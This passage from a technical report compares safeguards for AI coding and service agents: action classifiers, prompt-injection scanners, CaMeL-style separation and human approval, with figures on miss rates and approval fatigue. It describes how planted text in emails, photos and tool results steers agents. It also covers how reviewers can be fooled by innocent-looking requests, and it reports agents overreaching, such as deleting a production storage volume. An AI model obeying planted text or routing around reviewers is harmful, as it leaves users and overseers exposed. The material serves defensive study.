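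When the test was repeated on identical input, auto mode gave the same verdict about 95% of the time, whereas a policy engine would have done so every time. Willison objected to auto mode at its launch for this reason and preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also noticed that the default exceptions let an agent install any package a project lists as a dependency. The install command looks routine even if an attacker has tampered with one of those packages.

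### Cursor's and OpenAI's versions

Cursor's Auto-review uses a small model that can open files before it decides whether to allow an action. Gomes and McPeak found that models with less reasoning were not always faster, because a model that misunderstood a command could take longer to reach a worse answer. They built one test set from about 12 hours of the company's own coding sessions, reduced to 6,122 labelled cases, and added artificial cases for rare dangers such as reading secrets or changing production data. They also ran the same case repeatedly. If the results were split, such as six allowed and four blocked, they took this as a sign that the rules were unclear and rewrote them.

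In use, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a chat can contain many reviewed actions and the agent can often respond to a block by finding another route without involving the user. Gomes and McPeak give no false-negative rate, so their figures indicate how convenient the feature is but not how many dangerous actions it allows. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* advises users to treat the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

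OpenAI's version depends more on the sandbox. Codex acts without review inside it, and the reviewer checks only requests to do something outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

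OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of the artificial cases of overreach that OpenAI wrote to test it. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 cases from real sessions, so the results don't show that the reviewer is better. No published test compares all three products on the same actions.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Cursor Auto-review | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, project edits, approved commands | Approved calls, sandboxed commands | Anything the sandbox permits |
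| Reviewer can read tool results | No, apart from selected facts | Can inspect project files | Yes |
| Published friction | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | 4% of reviewed actions blocked | About 1% of reviewed actions denied |
| Published misses on overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | None | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The products differ most in what the reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer could therefore check whether "job abc123" appeared in a list, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do. However, text that an attacker plants in a tool result can then reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Cursor accepts a similar risk by letting its classifier open files.

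Trębacz and colleagues and OpenAI's documentation both warn against relying on the reviewer alone. The reviewer never reads what happens inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its aims could make a harmful request look innocent. OpenAI also advises companies that get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder the agent needs, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

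### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that new sessions on most of its plans would start in auto mode. To support the change, it cited evidence including an experiment in which auto mode stopped far more planted dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the repository. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had held back. Auto mode caught about half of the held-back attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and held-back attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-back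 result is better evidence of progress, because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had already seen.

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from production sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage like deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

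The comparison covers only sessions that the safety system flagged, so it does not give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. The two rates would be equal if the system flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4). Anthropic published neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot check which mode had the lower overall rate of serious harm.

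Users also chose their own mode. Developers who approve each step by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions may run longer and contain more actions, which would bias the comparison the other way. A model assigned the grades, the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and the publisher sells the product. The comparison is still useful evidence that handing approval to a model does not make serious accidents much more common, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

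Both the classifier's accuracy and its rules have changed. In March the default rules blocked an agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. They now allow such pushes in the repository the user is working on, unless the content breaks another rule. An error rate measured in March is therefore based on an older definition of "dangerous", so a company should rerun its own tests after an update.

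### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

It is tempting to multiply error rates. If an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of wrong refunds, only 0.1% should remain. The correct formula is:

P(mistake gets through) = P(agent errs) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent erred)

The last term has to be measured on the agent's own mistakes. A retailer that tests its reviewer on invented errors, such as a refund for an item nobody ordered, may find that it misses 10% of them. But if the refund policy has an ambiguous sentence about "damage in transit" and both models misread it in the same way, the reviewer will miss nearly every resulting mistake, so it will add cost but very little safety.

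Two models can make the same error because they had similar training or read the same misleading information. Auto mode reduces the second problem by hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier, but the classifier comes from the same model family as the agent. It runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and according to Anthropic, it can fall back to the model the session is using.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat, at least in code review. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports a test by GitHub on 219 proposed changes. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. Both companies' models missed the remaining third or so. The test provides only limited evidence about how often the models make the same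 errors, because the two models shared a budget that a single model could use alone.

More reviewers also take more time. GitHub's most thorough service uses eight reviewers on three models, with a median cost of $7.90 and time of 12 minutes. That cost and delay are reasonable before merging a large code change, but not before each of an agent's shell commands. The retailer could use a slower review for a $2,000 refund that can wait until midnight, but hardly for every refund of a $60 lamp.

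A different kind of check is often more useful than a second model's review. A rule that compares the customer number with the login does not misread ambiguous sentences, so its errors are mostly unrelated to the agent's. The retailer should use rules for everything it can check against its records and use the reviewing model only for what remains, such as whether the photo supports the complaint.

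### Adapting the design to a refund desk

Auto mode treats the user's words as authorisation, which makes sense when the user is a developer working on their own project. At a refund desk, the user is a customer, who may be lying. "Refund all six lamps" is a direct and specific request, but the customer has no authority to approve it.

Sharma and colleagues found by accident that auto mode's verdicts depend on where an instruction appears. To test auto mode, they had to make the agent propose particular calls. When they put the instruction to do so in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, including the harmful ones. To get meaningful verdicts, they had to move the instruction to the system prompt, the text in which a developer configures the agent.

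A retailer that builds its own reviewer should therefore take authorisation from the refund policy and treat the customer's message as a claim to check. It can still borrow the rest of the design, including the low-compute first stage, the hidden explanations and the limit on repeated attempts. It would have to measure error rates itself, because all the published ones come from coding or simulated tasks.

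### Keeping people on high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its March account, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every action. It is an improvement for people who had switched off the checks. For a command that could delete a customer database, even a 9% chance of missing an unauthorised attempt, the low end of the 9% to 30% interval, is high.

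A classifier can also select which work people review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes an effort to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverted changes. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary, one classifier assigns each code change a risk level. Low-risk changes such as documentation need no human approval if they pass the automatic checks, ordinary product changes need one, and the riskiest need two. A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when its risk level does not require it.

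From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. The team also uses automatic tests, several AI reviews and gradual releases, so the risk levels may explain only part of the improvement. Changes to some parts of the code always go to a person. The retailer could likewise send every refund above $200 to staff under a fixed rule that a mistaken classifier could not override.

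### Maturity

Action classifiers are on by default in widely used coding products. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health data, and Cursor turns on Auto-review for new users. Codex offered a classifier as an option in May 2026, but OpenAI still listed the user as the default reviewer. The technique went from research preview to default in about five months, and independent testing has not kept up. The two outside studies of auto mode used stress tests and simulated tasks, and the only figures from real work come from the companies that sell the products.

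## Keeping outside text from steering the agent

Written rules and reviewing models check an action after the agent has proposed it. Companies can also protect the agent earlier, when it reads a web page, an email or a photo in which someone has planted instructions. They can scan outside text for such instructions, or keep it away from the model that chooses the actions.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

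The harness joins the developer's prompt, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this weakness with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers fixed that by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such boundary, so if a recruiter asks it to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line asking for approval, the model may treat that line as part of its task. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

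The damage that outside text can cause depends on what the agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker's text could trick such an agent into sending out the private data. An email assistant has all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. Even loading an image from a website can send data out, because the request can carry it. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

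The refund agent also has all three if it can look up any customer's order, because a fraudster could try to make it reveal a stranger's address. If it can access only the logged-in customer's orders, the fraudster can obtain only their own data. David C recommends the same principle, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it reads. The retailer still needs its limits on payments, because a planted instruction can trigger an undeserved refund without using any private data.

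### Scanning what the tools return

In Claude Code's auto mode, a detector that Anthropic calls a *probe* checks files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the content, so a false alarm does not deprive it of information it needs.

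The action classifier then evaluates the agent's next tool call without the planted text in its input. According to Anthropic, an attack has to get past the probe, redirect the agent and produce a call that the classifier rates as safe and in line with the request.

Some detectors discard whatever they flag, which can stop the user's task along with the attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which an agent under attack finished only 16% of its tasks with a detector called PromptGuard. Discarding can also stop tasks when there is no attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector called PIGuard reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. This might be a serious problem for a refund desk, because genuine complaints are full of requests and demands.

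Detectors have failed against attackers who adapt to them. *AutoDojo* found this for PIGuard, and Willison (2026) reported an outside researcher's successful attack on auto mode. Ray argues on theoretical grounds that such failures should be expected, because error rates measured on ordinary use do not carry over to an attacker who can change what the detector reads.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

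The best published result for an agent with such a detector comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned and published. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each 10 times, for 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm a real user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

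| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% (auto mode) | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% (Auto-review) | 19.03% |

The Claude row provides almost no evidence about scanning, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, that is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the drop to zero could be chance. The Codex row is better evidence that a safeguard outside the model can help. With the same model, Auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42. But Auto-review judges proposed actions, so this result does not isolate the effect of scanning either.

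The comparison between the two companies also needs caution. Anthropic paid for the test and sells one of the products. The testers optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model whose results were not reported, so none of the reported models faced attacks designed specifically for it. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

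Zero successes in 720 attempts also don't rule out some risk. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once gives a sample of 72, so up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. Neither limit applies to other kinds of attack.

### Repeated attempts and training

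If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes benchmark attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be 3.0%. The measured rate is probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts tend to fail together. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%. The 15-attempt rates matter because a fraudster can send a refund desk 15 messages at almost no cost.

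The measured rate also depends heavily on which attacks are used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests. The rate was 19.03% in the Trajectory Labs test without review. Neither figure is the probability that a company using the model will suffer a breach.

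Developers make models more resistant to attacks by collecting successful ones and training the model to withstand them, but a larger collection is not necessarily better. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their vulnerability. The new attacks succeeded on as many as 19 tasks against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks, but on at most 11 against the copy trained on 4,282. The researchers suspect that the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few attacks.

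The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time, and persistent attackers succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. One of the agents completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than before the training. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how varied its test attacks were, as well as how many it used.

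### How CaMeL handles an invoice

Separating untrusted text from tool use does not require anyone to recognise an attack. Willison proposed an early version in 2023, in which one model plans and uses tools while another, without tools, reads untrusted text. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich extended the idea in a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains in detail in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

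Suppose an employee at the retailer writes, "Pay the invoice in the latest email from Brightlamp", an invented supplier. CaMeL's planning model turns the request into a short program, simplified here:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Brightlamp")
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the invoice number, amount and bank account",
    email, output_schema=Invoice)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount,
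    reference=invoice.number)
```

The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The planning model writes the program after reading only the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never reads the email.
2. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside.
3. The second, *quarantined* model reads the email and fills in the three fields. It cannot pay or send anything.
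4. The interpreter gives all three fields the email's label, because they came from the email.
5. Before it calls the payment tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. If the policy requires the bank account to come from the retailer's own supplier register, the interpreter stops the payment or asks the employee.

A fraudster who has tampered with the email could try several things:

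| Planted in the email | Result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the customer list | Nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the model reading the email has no tools |
| The fraudster's bank account | The interpreter stops the payment, because the account number came from the email |
| An amount of $6,000 instead of $600 | The result depends on the policy for amounts |

Using two separate models would stop the customer list from being forwarded, but the labels are still necessary because the quarantined model could return the fraudster's account number, and the program would pay that account. A better program would take the account number from the supplier register.

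The amount is harder to protect because genuine invoice amounts also come from outside. A policy that refused every outside amount would block every invoice. The retailer could compare the amount with its purchase order or have a person confirm it.

Labels have to follow the data through every calculation. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, write this as a rule about sets. In their examples, U marks untrusted data and S marks secret data. If the program calculates a value z from x and y, then:

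label(z) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

If the quarantined model summarises the email (labelled U) together with the retailer's confidential price list (labelled S), the summary carries both labels. One policy can then forbid sending data labelled S to outsiders, and another can forbid using data labelled U as a payment destination.

### CaMeL's security and its cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel and office software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) concludes that CaMeL stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Other reports agree about the security but find a larger drop in completed tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a rerun of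 the benchmark using an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between those completion rates. CaMeL's planner must write the code that processes a tool's results before seeing any of them, so it needs an exact description of their format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. On a benchmark of 112 professional tasks, where several agents work together, CaMeL still lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink as models improve.

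Those runs used no policies restricting where data could go. In the invoice example, that setup would have blocked the instruction to forward the customer list but not the payment to the fraudster's account. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company considering this design should therefore measure the completion rate with its own policies switched on.

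Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attacks on each of the five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Older models accounted for most of the difference. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, so the measured benefit is small for the strongest models. The main argument for separation is that planted text cannot add a step to the program, even if the attack is new.

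This guarantee makes the agent less flexible. CaMeL cannot safely carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps would have to come from the email. Someone also has to write and maintain the data policies.

### Improvements since CaMeL

In the multi-agent test, the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. Each agent kept outside text away from its own planner but could include that text in its instructions to another agent, whose planner then trusted it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and preserving the labels. No attack succeeded against this version. On the professional tasks, it lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

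Garby and colleagues addressed errors in the tracking itself. CaMeL can miss a leak when a secret makes the program skip a step, because the interpreter updates labels only for steps that run. Their system uses the proof checker Lean to verify that secret data cannot affect public results, except by determining whether the program finishes. Programs can still reclassify untrusted data as trusted, but only explicitly. On the banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. With its checks always on, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks off.

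Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with an average of about 40 branches per task for the situations the agent might meet. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still cannot add a step, but false information on the screen can determine which planned branch runs.

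### Separation at the refund desk

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so at a refund desk the customer would set the plan. The fixed workflow described earlier avoids this because the retailer's code sets the steps. The model that reads the customer's message and photo only judges whether the refund policy covers the claim.

Text hidden in the photo could still cause the model to accept the claim. The retailer would lose $60 on the lamp, but the hidden text could not change the payment card, raise the amount or retrieve another customer's order. A retailer with a predictable task can get much of the benefit of separation this way, without a planning model or CaMeL's interpreter.

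### Maturity

Auto mode in Claude Code, a widely used product, scans tool results by default. Scanning is a useful extra layer, but the published tests do not establish how much protection it adds to a model that already resists most attacks.

CaMeL and the systems that extend it are research prototypes. They offer stronger guarantees than a detector does, but the agent would complete fewer tasks and the company using it would have to write its own data policies.

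## Human approval and what reviewers catch

Several of the designs described so far pass their hardest cases to a person. The fixed workflow escalates a refund when the model answers "unsure", Claude Code goes back to the user after repeated blocks, and CaMeL's interpreter can ask an employee about a bank account. They all rely on that person to notice mistakes. Researchers have begun to measure how often people do, and the rate depends heavily on what the person sees and how many requests they have already reviewed.

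### Four forms of human review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Once the limits are in place, a person can take part in four ways:

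| Form | Refund-desk example | What the person needs to know | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A clerk confirms every refund before payment | What the action will change and whether anyone authorised it | Seconds per request, but many requests |
| Approving a plan | A manager approves the steps for clearing a backlog of complaints | The goal, the policy and any step that could do damage | Minutes, once per task |
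| Reviewing finished work | A clerk checks completed cases against the records | The result, the original evidence and a standard to judge it by | Minutes per case |
| Intervening when something looks wrong | A supervisor stops the agent after an alarm | What the agent is doing now and how to stop it | Little on a quiet day, but someone has to be available |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that human review is not a real control if the reviewer receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the change has happened. Reviewing finished work therefore suits an unmerged code change but is much less useful for a refund that has already reached the customer's bank.

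### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared human approval with its auto mode classifier before making auto mode the default in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

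The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
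| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the likely explanation, though some of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click quickly get there sooner.

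The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they might have read less carefully than someone guarding their own company's database. The experiment also tested only one kind of prompt, a single dangerous command, so it doesn't measure how well people judge plans or refunds. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that scored higher. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands either side blocked, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to reverse the result, but 13.6% is not a general measure of human attention.

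### Why approval becomes a habit

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. A more revealing figure is that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

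*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

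Many approval prompts also give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little, such as a request to run a script that did not show the script's contents.

People do much better with a few clear requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The group blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Each prompt described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount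 involved. Participants took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Some of the actions they approved were hardly dangerous. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68%. But 18 prompts are too few to tire most people, and over a third contained overreach, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one.

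Yan also tested whether people would decide better in advance. Another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

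### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Users tend to have opinions about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people make about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Someone who asked for a new checkout page can tell whether a plan describes the page they wanted, but may have no view on which command should install a package.

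Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is good evidence that people read plans, but not that they find the errors in them.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in an agent's planning and execution with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. Participants who could edit the plan and supervise its execution helped repair flawed plans. However, plausible but wrong plans misled them into trusting the agent, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Being involved also took more mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions. Current agents are much stronger than those in the study, so users now probably have fewer flawed plans to repair and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

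Plan approval works best against misunderstandings that exist before work starts. If the agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" had first listed the shared branches it meant to delete, the user could have limited the cleanup to branches on their own machine. Plan approval offers little protection against decisions the agent makes partway through. The PocketOS agent chose to delete a storage volume only after its credentials failed, so an earlier plan would not have included the deletion.

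### Reviewing finished work

Reviewers of finished work can miss serious errors and still feel sure of themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code.

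Participants found and fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company learns little from asking reviewers whether they are sure.

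A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden defect came directly after a task with failed tests, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The second group has only 11 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user, so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the new display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display than with the old one. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

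Checking only at the end also wastes work, since one early error can spoil every later step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints inside a task by weighing the time spent on confirmations against the time needed to find an error and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The gain depends on the agent's error rate, so a more reliable agent needs fewer checkpoints.

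### Letting the agent run and stepping in

As users gain experience, they more often let the agent work and interrupt it when necessary. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and its next stop.

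Anthropic interprets the two trends as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous actions users catch. Users also have to interrupt before the damage is done, and PocketOS lost its database to a single request.

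The agent can also ask for human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions let a person step in without constantly monitoring the agent, provided the agent recognises when it is unsure.

The same study's estimate that 73% of tool calls have some human involvement is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the people involved would have noticed a mistake.

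Software can also watch for trouble and call a person. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for unusual effort, reasoning and screen activity in agents that operate a computer. With its false-alarm rate capped at 10%, it detected 41% of failures. When a stronger model took over after its alarms, that model rescued 23 of 70 failing tasks. A human supervisor might do better or worse, but could not respond to failures that raised no alarm.

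### When a review is worth its cost

A company can decide which actions to escalate by comparing the expected loss with and without a review. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus c. The review is worthwhile when:

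p × L × d > c

Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, a wrong refund costs $500, and a review costs $2, or four minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. Using the two detection rates from Anthropic's experiment as examples gives:

| Detection rate | Expected saving per review | Decision | Smallest loss worth a $2 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 1% × $500 × 0.136 = $0.68 | Skip the review | About $1,471 |
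| 89% | 1% × $500 × 0.89 = $4.45 | Review | About $225 |

The reviewer has to catch at least 40% of errors to justify the $2 cost. For a $60 lamp, even a perfect reviewer would save only 60 cents, so the retailer should rely on cheaper checks.

Both detection rates were measured on shell commands, and the 89% is a model's rate, so the retailer has to measure its own staff. It could occasionally put a refund it knows is wrong into the queue and record whether the clerk stops it before payment. The vendor tested the 1,053 testers the same way.

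If a classifier reviews refunds first and stops 89% of the wrong ones, the error rate among those it approves falls to about 0.11%. If people then catch only 5% of the remaining errors, as in the experiment, reviewing a $500 refund saves about 3 cents on average. A $2 review would pay for itself only when the possible loss exceeded about $35,000. A deleted production database can easily cost that much, which is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice and keep reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand.

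The simple rule leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing good actions. If a reviewer refuses a share f of correct actions, and each refusal costs w in delays and complaints, the full condition is:

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × w

It also treats d as fixed, although each extra review may make the next one less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating 64% of the actions reduced that share to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired.

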